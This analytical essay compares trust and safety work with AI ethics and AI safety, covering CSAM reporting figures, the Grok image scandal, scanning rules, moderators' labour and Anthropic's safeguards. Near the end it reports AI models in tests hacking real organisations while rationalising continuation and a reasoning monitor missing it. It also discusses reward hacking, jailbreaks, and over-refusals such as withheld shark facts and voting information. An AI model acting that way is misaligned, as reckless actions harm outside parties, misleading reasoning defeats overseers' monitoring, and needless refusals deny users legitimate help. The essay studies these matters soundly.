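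NCMEC's own totals are just as hard to interpret. It received more than 20 million reports in 2024, as Kelley and colleagues note. In 2025, more than a million reports had some connection to AI, and NCMEC has said that most came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data collected for training models. That count mostly reflects how thoroughly Amazon searched its training data, and a company that had not searched would have looked better because it would have had nothing to report.

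The IWF counts what its analysts find and confirm, so its figures depend less on companies' reporting habits. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,440, an increase of 26,362%, according to IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026). Together, these figures imply that AI-generated still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The percentage increase in videos means little because it starts from a base of 13, but the rise is still alarming because 65% of the videos fell into the most severe legal category. The fall in still images could mean only that analysts spent their time on videos. Any fall was temporary, since the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

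| Who counts | What the number covers | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reports to NCMEC | 75,027 (January–June 2025) | 126,597 (January–June 2026) |
| IWF | Reports confirmed as child sexual abuse, AI-generated or not | about 291,000 (2024) | 311,610 (2025) |
| IWF | AI-generated images and videos | about 7,000 (2024) | 8,029 (2025) |
| IWF | AI-generated videos only | 13 (2024) | 3,440 (2025) |
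| IWF and Childline | Children's reports of sexual images they believe someone faked | 397 (all of 2025) | 420 (January–June 2026) |

The last row comes from Report Remove, a service that lets British children ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that the images were not necessarily made with AI. Each report still comes from a child who believes somebody has faked a picture of them, which no company's total can show.

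New laws change the totals as well. In 2026 British regulations began requiring certain platforms to send reports to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. The agency's count will therefore grow regardless of how much abuse occurs. Encryption lowers the totals, because a service that can no longer read its users' messages will report less even if abuse increases.

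The same problem affects red teaming. The Tech Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be 50% of 1,000 attempts but 0.005% of ten million. It argues that judging companies by the raw number encourages them to test less. The argument is sound, though the coalition's members have an obvious interest in making it. The coalition has also written a standard form for sending AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC. The form marks images that came from a test and have no ordinary suspect or victim, so that police don't spend days looking for a child who does not exist.

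Investigators need time to investigate the reports that matter. Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that companies deleted the underlying evidence too soon for many police forces to use it. The REPORT Act of May 2024 requires companies to keep that evidence for a year. The reform came from studying how reports get from companies to detectives, which neither camp in the AI risk debate has shown much interest in.

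### Grok and the images on X

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI had built into the platform, to alter photographs of real people, including children. They asked it to show women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly under the original pictures.

X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026 it said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

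The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another, so Ofcom could investigate what appeared on X but not the creation of images in the separate Grok app, where a user talks only to the chatbot. The Crime and Policing Act has since given ministers the power to amend the Online Safety Act for AI chatbots, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*.

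In an opinion article summarised by Newser, Pfefferkorn used the scandal to renew the case for a safe harbour law, which would let developers test their models without fear of prosecution. She also called for immediate congressional hearings. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supported the law but doubted that xAI was much interested in making Grok safer.

That doubt seems justified. The legal barrier explains why a company might not know whether its model can produce the worst material, but an xAI employee could have discovered this problem in a minute by uploading a photograph of a consenting adult colleague and asking Grok to put them in a bikini. A child-safety specialist would have added that anyone who can do this to an adult will soon try it on a child, but such advice helps only if somebody with authority over the product wants to hear it.

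The case also shows how much child safety and the ethics camp have in common. Most of the people in the altered photographs were women, and such nonconsensual sexual images are close to what Birhane and colleagues had warned about. But the images of children gave regulators a stronger legal basis. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2023 count in which CSAM was illegal in all but ten countries, while laws on fake sexual images of adults are newer and vary much more.

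### Private messages, false reports and wider controls

The best-known objection to child-safety work is that it requires companies to search private conversations. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to look for it. Pfefferkorn attributes this to the Constitution. If the government ordered the search, a court might treat the company as a government agent and exclude the evidence. Most large platforms search voluntarily.

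Britain has gone further, but not as far as many campaigners wanted. On 16 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom will require large platforms to look for CSAM that nobody has identified before, but only in content users share publicly. Ofcom said it has no power to order scanning on people's devices. For encrypted group chats, a platform may judge the whole group by its picture, its description or coded terms that British police have confirmed. Ofcom admitted that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

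In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments*, the IWF argues for a method it calls upload prevention. Software on the phone would compare a picture with a list of hashes before the app encrypted the message, and block the picture if it matched. The IWF maintains that this also protects privacy, because nobody reads the messages and the victims in the pictures have a right to privacy too. Critics answer that the software could search for anything added to the list, and that users cannot tell from the hashes what the list contains.

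Generated images make the IWF's position harder to defend, because a hash list cannot detect a picture that an offender has just made. The phone would need a classifier for that, and since nearly all pictures in private messages are innocent, most of its alarms would be false.

A false alarm about CSAM is also worse than most moderation mistakes. A father who photographs his daughter's rash for a doctor could lose his account and have to explain himself to the police. Ofcom's new rules make this more serious because platforms will have to ban adults permanently for sharing CSAM, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images that somebody sent them. Specialists point out that NCMEC reviews reports before passing them to the police, and that investigators then look at the evidence again. These checks protect people from wrongful prosecution better than they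 protect them from losing their accounts and email.

A broader complaint is that child protection helps governments win support for controls that go well beyond it. The British testing defence began as a clause about CSAM alone and grew to include extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, an extension few people would object to. The IWF's campaign on "uncensored" AI is more open to dispute. The IWF published a poll in which 82% of British adults said the government must make sure such systems are safe by design. Requiring this by law could restrict openly available models that people use for many lawful purposes, including fiction and medical research.

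Specialists reply that offenders choose those models because the models have no safeguards, and that lawmakers can write the rules narrowly. The new British offence supports the second point. It applies to a model that someone has made or adapted to produce abuse images. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A person has a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what a model was for.

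Child-safety organisations also differ over how much they want to change. The IWF concentrates on illegal images, while the 5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights group, focuses on companies' business models. *Advancing Trust & Safety* (Evans, 2025), a report for the foundation, recommends that trust and safety staff be able to halt or withdraw an AI system that is not safe enough, and that governments make companies remove design features that keep children online longer than they would choose. These recommendations go beyond what a hash list can do. They concern corporate power, and the ethics camp has made similar demands for years.

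## Whether trust and safety belongs with AI ethics

Child-safety groups that criticise business models sound much like the ethics camp, which suggests a simpler answer than a third constituency. Trust and safety might just be the branch of AI ethics that works inside companies. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Both groups deal with harm to identifiable people now.
2. Both believe that technical fixes fail without knowledge of how people live and speak.
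3. Both draw on human rights and on the experience of the people a system affects.
4. Some people have worked in both.

### Present harm and social knowledge

The field's early history supports the premise about present harm. In 2009 Del Harvey was almost alone in handling abuse at Twitter, which was mainly concerned with spam, impersonation and copyright. Harvey asked Danielle Citron, a law professor who had written the article "Cyber Civil Rights", for help explaining to managers what online stalking is and how much damage it does. Citron tells the story in an interview with Jackson (2025) in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*. Staff at other companies soon asked for the same help, and Citron went on to advise Facebook. Part of trust and safety therefore grew directly out of civil rights scholarship.

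But the word "identifiable" fits trust and safety better than AI ethics. A stalking victim can report the stalker, while a tenant rejected by a biased screening program may never learn about the bias. The word "now" has also become less accurate, since safeguards staff at AI companies try to prevent biological attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

The best evidence on social knowledge comes from a study by Blackwell, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter and runs trust and safety operations at Mozilla. The study was published in 2025, but it draws on six workshops that Blackwell held over Zoom in June and July 2022. The 33 participants had a combined 230 years of experience in content moderation. Eighteen had worked in the industry, at companies such as Meta, Twitter and Discord. Most of the others were academics or worked for civil society groups. One of them was Sarah Myers West, managing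 director of the AI Now Institute, which belongs to the ethics camp.

Participants began by listing obstacles to good moderation and choosing the three most important. In pairs, they drew a map of how moderation works, then redrew it as if money and technology were no problem. Finally, each group worked out what could happen within one, five and ten years to get from the first map to the second. Blackwell coded the transcripts for common themes.

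The participants agreed that good moderation depends on context and that large platforms remove it. One mentioned a major dataset in which about a third of the annotators disagreed even about posts rated "toxic". Another moderated a community where Americans found an insult unacceptable that Australians used all the time. Language models that can read a written policy work better than the software of 2022, and a good one can recognise the Australian usage, but it still cannot settle whose standards should apply when an Australian and an American talk to each other.

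Dave Willner, a trust and safety professional, thinks consistent enforcement deserves more attention than the values behind the rules, whereas many in the ethics camp would say the values are the main problem.

### Human rights and the people affected

Trust and safety bodies, such as the counter-terrorism forum GIFCT, often say they are committed to human rights. In *Trust and Safety's Blindspots*, Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) doubt that the field keeps this commitment. They run a centre in Argentina that studies free expression, and they compare platforms' rules with the standards of the Inter-American human rights system, which covers much of the Americas.

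Those standards require any limit on speech to be clear and precise, but platforms' rules are often vague and change frequently. The standards also allow restrictions on inflammatory speech only if it is linked to violence or to calls for imminent lawless action. Most platforms remove much more. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte want trust and safety to adopt a narrower idea of safety, and they accept that more people would get hurt or offended as a result. They would rely more on tools that let users block one another.

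Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte concede that human rights law binds states much more firmly than companies, and that it is unsettled whether the region's ban on prior censorship covers private firms. Even so, their argument weakens the premise that human rights law unites trust and safety with AI ethics. A platform that deletes a racist but non-violent post will please many people in the ethics camp but violate the standard that Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte defend. Trust and safety and AI ethics may well agree about that post, but their agreement would not be based on human rights law.

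The premise about affected groups has a different weakness. Companies consult people without giving them any power. One of Blackwell's participants, an activist from the Middle East, had worked with groups in several countries to compile lists of homophobic and transphobic terms for Facebook. They did it for free and never saw the company use the lists. In 2025, Tech Policy Press described the relationship between large technology companies and civil society as increasingly ineffectual.

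### People who have worked in both

Anika Collier Navaroli is the clearest example of someone who moved from AI ethics to trust and safety. Navaroli's March 2024 talk, published by the Columbia Journalism Review as *The Role of Journalism, Law, and Trust & Safety*, describes a career that began in AI ethics before most people used the term. In 2015 Navaroli was studying facial recognition and predictive policing at Data & Society, a research institute, and then took a job at the civil rights organisation Color of Change. During a visit to Twitter in late 2016, Navaroli complained about its policies, and the head of trust and safety asked how to fix them. Navaroli had no answer but kept thinking about the question.

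Navaroli joined Twitter's trust and safety team in 2019, warned its leaders for months that people were planning violence for 6 January 2021, and wrote the arguments that led to Donald Trump's suspension two days after the attack on the Capitol. Navaroli later left the industry and began criticizing it. In the 2024 talk, Navaroli said that self-regulation had failed even when trust and safety teams had the most resources, and that AI companies had "carbon copied" it. Navaroli wants Congress to set up an independent body with powers like those of air accident investigators.

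Rumman Chowdhury's career is weaker evidence. The team she led at Twitter looked for bias in the company's own algorithms, which is AI ethics work that happened to take place at a platform.

These careers show that a person can hold both sets of beliefs, but suggest that the jobs require different knowledge. Navaroli had researched biased technology for years without learning how to write a rule that Twitter could enforce. Few people seem to take this route, since Navaroli never met a trust and safety colleague with the same training in journalism and media law.

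### Who profits, and whether the product should exist

People in the ethics camp often ask whether a company should build a system at all. The full title of "Stochastic Parrots" ends with the question "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" A trust and safety team usually starts work after executives have decided to build the system, and its success helps keep the product on the market. When Facebook launched live video, people soon used it to broadcast rapes. By Citron's account, Mark Zuckerberg responded by hiring 3,000 more moderators and left the product running.

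Citron and Waldman provide evidence that this problem is general. They write that for decades US technology companies pointed to their moderation, their safety features and the teams behind them to resist laws that would have held the companies accountable for abuse on their services. An employee could therefore help the company escape accountability just by doing good work. In a draft that Jackson quotes, Citron and Waldman add that the field's practices developed "in response to corporate self interest" and not necessarily to serve the public interest.

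Citron would like to believe that advocates persuaded companies to pay for safety, but thinks market pressure mattered more. Facebook and Twitter were drafting rules on threats and bullying around 2010, mostly in private, but Citron dates the serious spending to about 2014. By then the press was covering Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video gaming, and the spread of film stars' nude photographs. Advertisers objected to seeing their brands next to rape threats. The field's vocabulary still reflects this pressure. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte quote an industry glossary that lists protecting "brand safety", which means keeping a company's name away from embarrassing material, among the purposes of trust and safety.

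Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who is now chief research officer at the Integrity Institute, gave Jackson a kinder account. He said a few employees usually notice a problem long before the public does, then use the bad press, when it comes, to win an argument they have been losing for a year. After the scandal over Russian interference, Facebook encouraged all its product teams to set up integrity groups. Ari Waldman, Citron's co-author, replied that executives can allow any number of such teams but give them no power, so staff feel heard while nothing changes. Allen largely agreed. In early 2021 Facebook reorganised its civic integrity team and told about half of the members that it had no more integrity work for them. Some of them later founded the Integrity Institute.

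Many practitioners know the ethics camp's criticism from experience. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said in Blackwell's workshops that anything Facebook introduced to reduce harm also reduced engagement, which affected the share price. Kat Lo, a former Instagram researcher, named shareholders and venture capital as the main obstacles and was "trying to stop short of saying 'capitalism'". A programme manager at Discord came close to asking whether the product should exist, suggesting that laws might even discourage companies from existing if they could not avoid harming society.

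Blackwell's sample may make such opinions look more common than they are. She approached industry staff she already had some relationship with, because taking part could put their jobs at risk, and she did not count how many participants held each view. But the criticism did not come only from the academics in the workshops, since Disabato, Lo and the Discord manager had all worked for platforms. Allen also mentioned a survey in which 84% of Integrity Institute members wanted more regulation of social media. Disappointed integrity workers founded the institute, so its members are probably more critical than their colleagues, though they are still insiders.

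Practitioners and ethics scholars who agree about the problem may want different remedies. A former Meta researcher in the workshops asked companies to invest more in integrity, and Allen wants people who care about these issues to stay inside the platforms, because otherwise nobody there will care. A scholar who thinks a product should not exist could reply that the people who stay only make it last longer.

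### Watching and punishing users

AI ethics researchers mostly study harm caused by companies and governments, while trust and safety staff mostly look for harm caused by users. Some trust and safety practitioners, however, also see their own institution as a source of harm. Ong, who worked on criminal justice reform before joining the industry, argues that platforms govern their users and that every classifier setting involves a value judgement. Ong also admits that, with layoffs and pressure from executives, ethical questions rarely stay in mind for long.

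Trust and safety staff sometimes carry out the harm themselves. Disabato recalled foreign governments asking Facebook to remove real accounts that had criticised them, which they called "fake accounts". Facebook's leaders sometimes gave in, depending on the country, and the staff who had to remove the accounts felt morally conflicted. Laying off these staff does not solve the problem. According to Allen, President Erdoğan threatened before Turkey's last presidential election to block platforms that would not remove his opponents. Twitter had just laid off the people who might have negotiated a better outcome, and it complied.

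Enforcement also relies on methods that the ethics camp distrusts. Navaroli's research at Data & Society was about police surveillance. At an AI company, enforcement means using software to scan private conversations, banning people and occasionally calling the police.

Many of Blackwell's participants wanted a gentler system. Matthew Katsaros, who had worked at Twitter and Facebook, said analyses at several platforms had shown that only a very small share of people break the rules repeatedly. Others suggested teaching users the rules before punishing them. One proposed a scale of penalties, based on the work of the criminologist and restorative justice proponent John Braithwaite, that reserves severe measures for people who ignore mild ones. Companies have been reluctant to pay for this. Citron said that Facebook researchers found that telling users what they had done wrong made them stop,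 but that the researchers' managers rejected the idea as too expensive.

This partly answers the objection about punishment, but not the one about surveillance. A lesson in good manners may work on someone who has insulted a stranger, but it would not have stopped the romance scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI's investigators could not have found them without examining what they typed. Trust and safety teams have to decide how much surveillance a company should do, while ethics researchers can criticise it without making that decision.

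### The people who do the moderating

Outsourced moderators do the most distressing work, and several groups of them have taken action against the companies. In Barcelona, 2,062 moderators reviewed material for Meta in six languages. Their employer, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm Telus, cut their jobs in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. In September 2026 a small union, FIST, asked a court to cancel the redundancies, alleging retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in, and some had complained of psychological harm from violent material.

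Meta and Telus told the court that the reasons were economic, and the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package, so retaliation remains an allegation. The case still shows how much outsourcing protects a platform. Meta's lawyer called the relationship with the subsidiary "purely commercial". The decision to end one contract led to more than 2,000 people losing their jobs, and Meta did not have to dismiss any of them.

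TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. For *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, Elton (2026) interviewed Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, who said moderators see material including terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Ouazar will not let her children use TikTok. The company says automated tools accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. The remainder could be around five million videos, presumably the hardest to judge automatically. Automation spares people from seeing terrible things, but it also takes away their wages, and moderators already harmed psychologically by the work can lose their jobs too.

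The same kinds of workers now serve AI companies. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports on moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who demanded that the companies acknowledge the work's harm to people. One of them had taught science at a university before joining Sama, the firm that then did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa.

Red teaming resembles moderation, but a red-teamer may have to invent abuse as well as read it. For example, a red-teamer might play an adult who wants a chatbot's help in gaining a child's trust, and then read the answer. Counselling, secure contracts and limits on exposure would probably help both kinds of worker. But a red-teamer may also feel guilty about having written such things, and counselling designed for people who only view disturbing material could easily fail to address this.

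In-house trust and safety staff are on both sides of this issue. Disabato wanted companies to value moderators as they value engineers, including in pay. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies moderation work and has been a researcher at Twitter, would begin by abolishing outsourcing. Blackwell argues that salaried staff and contract moderators should organise together, since both lack the power to change how platforms work. But few precarious workers took part in the workshops, as Blackwell acknowledges, so almost all the evidence of solidarity comes from better-paid staff. A policy manager whose rules depend on thousands of low-paid reviewers may sincerely want them to earn more but have no budget to raise their pay.

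### Whether alignment is censorship

Some critics object to the control of content itself, whether an AI company calls it moderation or alignment. Wang and Göksel, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, define censorship as any intentional suppression of content by a state or a company. By this definition, AI developers censor when they filter training data, train a model to refuse, or add hidden instructions or filters to the finished product. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures.

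Wang and Göksel think the word "alignment" makes this control sound harmless. In their view, the usual debate is about whether models or users might become too powerful, and it leaves out the companies that already control the models and the governments that can pressure those companies. Trust and safety is open to the same criticism because it focuses on misuse.

They expect AI censorship to be worse than censorship on social media. Section 230 protects platforms that host users' posts, but it may not protect a company whose own model wrote the text, so the company has a reason to refuse too many requests. Wang and Göksel point out that ChatGPT would not explain lock picking even though anyone could find diagrams on Instagram. New models also learn partly from text that older models produced, and could inherit their gaps. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Daphne Keller gives a similar warning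 about platforms, arguing that laws on online speech already encourage companies to protect themselves by silencing lawful posts.

The definition is too broad to show that any particular restriction is wrong. It covers removing child abuse images from LAION's dataset, as well as the better filtering that Birhane and colleagues, who are critics of the industry, wanted for the same family of datasets. Wang and Göksel accept that censorship is not always objectionable. The important questions are therefore who decides what to restrict and whether anyone can challenge the decision.

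Several of Blackwell's participants rejected the comparison with censorship altogether. One compared moderation to the care of a public park, where banning activities that leave broken glass on the grass allows more people to enjoy it. The park analogy is a good defence of rules against harassment, which drives people out of a conversation, but it doesn't justify a chatbot's refusal to tell someone how to register to vote, because nobody else is in that conversation.

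The critics Wang and Göksel want AI companies to adopt some of the practices of a well-run platform, including standard transparency reports and a process for appealing against what a model refuses to say. Trust and safety teams at platforms have published such reports and handled appeals for years, while most of the AI tools that Gao and colleagues studied did not clearly describe a way to appeal.

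### Close allies with a different job

If a company planned to sell a companion chatbot to teenagers, an ethics researcher might argue that nobody should sell it, and could publish that argument whatever the company decided. A trust and safety specialist at the company might agree in private. But if executives went ahead, the specialist would have to write the rules on romantic conversation, find users in danger and decide how to respond. If the specialist refused, which might be admirable, the chatbot would reach teenagers with weaker protection.

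Trust and safety is better seen as an ally of the ethics camp than as part of it. Many practitioners could support the camp's demands on regulation, transparency and moderators' pay, and those who leave the industry, as Navaroli did, can join it fully. Contract moderators already fit better than salaried professionals, because their complaints about pay and working conditions concern the kind of injustice the camp was formed to oppose. The professionals who stay in the industry have their own method, and they use it mostly on products they did not choose and cannot withdraw.

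## Whether trust and safety belongs with AI safety

At TrustCon in July 2026, Del Harvey, who built Twitter's trust and safety organisation and now chairs TSPA, argued that AI safety is the next stage of trust and safety and hardly a new discipline. Magid reports that Harvey sees generative AI as the latest, and perhaps the most complex, technology to require the skills that companies developed to fight spam and abusive posts.

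Harvey shared the stage with David Orr, Anthropic's head of Safeguards, who talked about threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might do harm with a system and how. His examples ranged from sophisticated criminals to "chaos actors" and well-meaning users who misuse a model by accident. He said Anthropic prefers to deal with these risks before it releases a model, because retraining it later takes a lot of time and resources. Two of the dangers he mentioned, biological weapons and cyberattacks, are central worries of the AI safety camp. But everyone on his list is a user, and the list, at least in Magid's account, does not include a model that causes harm without any user wanting it to.

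TSPA would gain influence if AI safety counted as part of its field, so Harvey has a stake in the claim. Orr's career suggests more mixed origins. According to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*, he was director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind before he joined Anthropic. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, came from trust and safety at Coinbase.

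### The same tools for spam and weapons

Harvey's claim is easiest to defend for weapons. In a 2025 post recruiting engineers, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Orr explained that classifiers check every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus for dangerous content. His team combines the prompt, the answer and signals from the account to tell a biology student from someone planning an attack, and a marketplace's fraud team works in much the same way.

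The same department handles spam. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its staff found that spammers could use it to send more spam. Anthropic says it built new ways to detect this and made it possible to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include other methods that platform investigators would recognise. According to its report on the protections, the company pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. It also rewards people who find and report ways round its defences.

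Anthropic needed knowledge about nuclear weapons that it could not lawfully collect itself. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy or medicine. The agency could share the list because it revealed so little. Hash lists solved a similar problem for abuse images, but the nuclear list describes kinds of conversation, so it can also help detect conversations that nobody has seen before.

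Some of the work has no close parallel on a social network. Anthropic and its government partners run uplift tests, which measure how much more a person could do with the model than without it. The company also vets some users and gives them access without the usual restrictions. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and goes to selected partners. Vetting is a little like an appeal held in advance, because a legitimate researcher can explain the work before a classifier blocks it. Marketplaces do something similar when they ask a seller of medicines for a licence.

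Fields that share tools can still have different priorities. A commenter on Orr's post argued that preventing misuse at Anthropic lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment does, because criminals could use another company's model, a stolen one, or an open-weight one, while research on misalignment could help several companies at once. The commenter estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best models. Another commenter thought safeguards were worth working on mainly because their methods, and the policies built around them, might carry over to misalignment.

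Orr agreed that alignment is very important, but replied that one company's safeguards influence others, as Anthropic's had influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. His reply answers the point about other companies better than the point about open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguards. The commenters disputed how much the work matters, but neither suggested that stopping biological weapons falls outside AI safety.

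### Willner's comparison between alignment and moderation

Dave Willner made a more ambitious argument in the Harvard talk that Iyer transcribed. Willner said that the ways of steering AI models have "a lot of shared DNA" with content moderation. His reasoning concerned how developers trained chatbots in early 2024:

1. People, or another AI model, judge sample answers and pick out the desirable ones.
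2. Training then makes the model's answers more like the ones they picked.
3. After training, the developer adds filters that check what users ask and what the model replies.

At each step, a person or a program has to decide whether a text fits a rule. Moderators do the same, and Willner thinks they do it badly. If Facebook's staff could not agree on which abuse images to report, the people who grade a chatbot's answers will also disagree, and the model will learn from their inconsistent judgements.

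Willner's example was ChatGPT refusing, when it launched, to give facts about sharks. OpenAI had trained the model on a reasonable rule against helping to plan violence or describing it graphically, but the model wrongly applied it to dangerous animals. Facebook's contractors in India had made the same kind of mistake with photographs of people kissing, which they misclassified under a rule that was also reasonable.

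The comparison works less well for very capable systems. A moderator can usually understand a post at least as well as its author, so content moderation has never needed a way to judge material that the reviewer can't check alone. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 warning from OpenAI that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Researchers are looking for ways to do so. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one called debate, in which a second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the first system's answer. A person who could not have checked the answer alone may still be able to judge which side won.

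Training has also changed since Willner spoke. Models now learn partly from tasks that reward them for getting a result, so a badly designed task can teach them to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month in the spring of 2026 and found problems with more than 10% of them. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some of the flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use. A different part of Willner's experience is relevant here, because managers of moderation queues have seen reviewers make the same mistake. Such a manager could measure how often reviewers wrongly dismiss a flag, even without knowing why cheating on a programming task might make a model more dangerous elsewhere.

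### Whether a rude chatbot shows a loss of control

Scott Alexander connected content rules with the control of AI on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in December 2022, more than a year before Willner's talk. OpenAI had worked hard to stop its newly released chatbot, ChatGPT, from making racist remarks or explaining crimes, but users got it to do both by wording their requests in strange ways. Alexander said his argument didn't depend on whether readers cared about racist chatbots. A leading company had tried and failed to make its own system follow a rule, and people in the industry told him they had no better method ready for more powerful systems.

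Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, had run into the same difficulty when it tried to stop a story-writing model from ever describing violence. The researchers had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad answers to halve the model's failure rate, and clever prompts could still make it produce violent passages.

Suppose every further 6,000 corrections halved the rate again, which Alexander thought possible. After ten rounds, or 60,000 corrections, a chatbot that had broken a rule in one conversation in 1,000 would break it in about one in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 100 failures a day. The company could tolerate that many failures if they were insults, but not if they were usable instructions for spreading a disease.

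Alexander recognised that correcting one failure after another stops working once "even one failure would be disastrous", or once a system behaves well only while someone is watching. His argument therefore holds better for failures than for successes. A company that cannot make a chatbot follow a simple rule has poor control of the system, but getting it to follow the rule is much weaker evidence of good control, because a model can be polite in every conversation and still act dangerously when given a long task and access to other computers.

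Alexander wanted people who worry about racist AI to join forces with people who worry about lethal AI, because neither group can get what it wants until companies can control their models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a more technical reason for cooperation, which is that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text they learned from.

### Brand safety and the politics of a word

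Many in the AI safety camp think people compare the two fields because both happen to use the word "safety". Online platforms had long used it for work on problems such as pornography and racism, while the AI safety camp used it for preventing human extinction. Both meanings applied to chatbots once they became consumer products, and some people in the camp would now prefer to call their own subject "alignment" or "security".

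They also object to what they call confusing existential risk with brand safety. In their view, a system's danger depends mainly on how capable it is, and training it to be polite does not make it less capable. Some call a model's visible refusals "safety theatre". They fear that a polite model will seem safer than it is, or that people tired of pointless refusals will dismiss AI safety as censorship.

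The shark refusals fit this criticism well, since they protected nobody and made OpenAI's precautions look silly. But it does not fit Grok's altered photographs, because the harm to the women and children in them was much worse than embarrassment to a company. The critics are right that this was not existential risk, since stopping a chatbot from undressing strangers would have done little to keep a future system under control. The episode also gives outsiders some reason to distrust xAI's hidden safeguards against weapons, because the company failed to stop an abuse that everyone could see.

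In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted different names for preventing extinction and for making banks' software lend fairly, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". Yudkowsky suspected that some people who study bias were widening the term "AI safety" to destroy work on extinction. Someone who had attended a White House advisory committee meeting feared that grouping content moderation, which is political, with biological weapons would make both look like "woke AI". Albergotti agreed that the same people probably shouldn't handle both.

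Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the narrow meaning is the newer one. In her account, academic researchers and then trust and safety teams did the founding work on safe algorithms with a broad idea of safety, which the British government later tried to narrow. This is doubtful as a history of the phrase "AI safety", since Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the phrase has had the catastrophic meaning since it was first used. Nelson's claim about who did the early work is stronger, because platforms were trying to limit the harm done by automated systems long before most of their staff had heard of alignment.

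The Trump administration's visa restrictions show that the fear of being drawn into politics was reasonable. A government that dislikes content moderation may not distinguish between applicants who worked on hate speech and those who worked on nerve gas. A neutral name such as "Safeguards" might help a little. Splitting the teams would deprive the people who build classifiers against weapons of colleagues who know how users get around classifiers.

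### Harm without an abuser

Every tool described so far is designed for cases in which a person wants something harmful. PBS reported that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests, days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Nobody had asked the models to attack a real company. The tests were cybersecurity exercises against fictional targets, and the models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had left a connection open by mistake.

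In its later assessment, Anthropic found that the models' reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless, or willing to do harm to finish a task. In the most serious case, the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong signs that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

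A trust and safety team could still have used some of its tools even though there was no user to ban, because a classifier can block an attack without knowing who is behind it. Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, as testers usually do. Its staff later found that the classifiers on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents. Such filters are therefore useful, though critics who call them theatre are right that the underlying model would do the damage without them.

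Another kind of monitor, which read the models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident. It concluded that no real harm was taking place because the model repeatedly made statements about a simulation. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake when they first concluded that the models had believed they were in a simulation. They later admitted that they had relied too heavily on what the models said. An experienced fraud investigator might have been more careful, because investigators learn to judge people by what they do. OpenAI's team was similarly cautious when the Cambodian scammers boasted about how much they had made.

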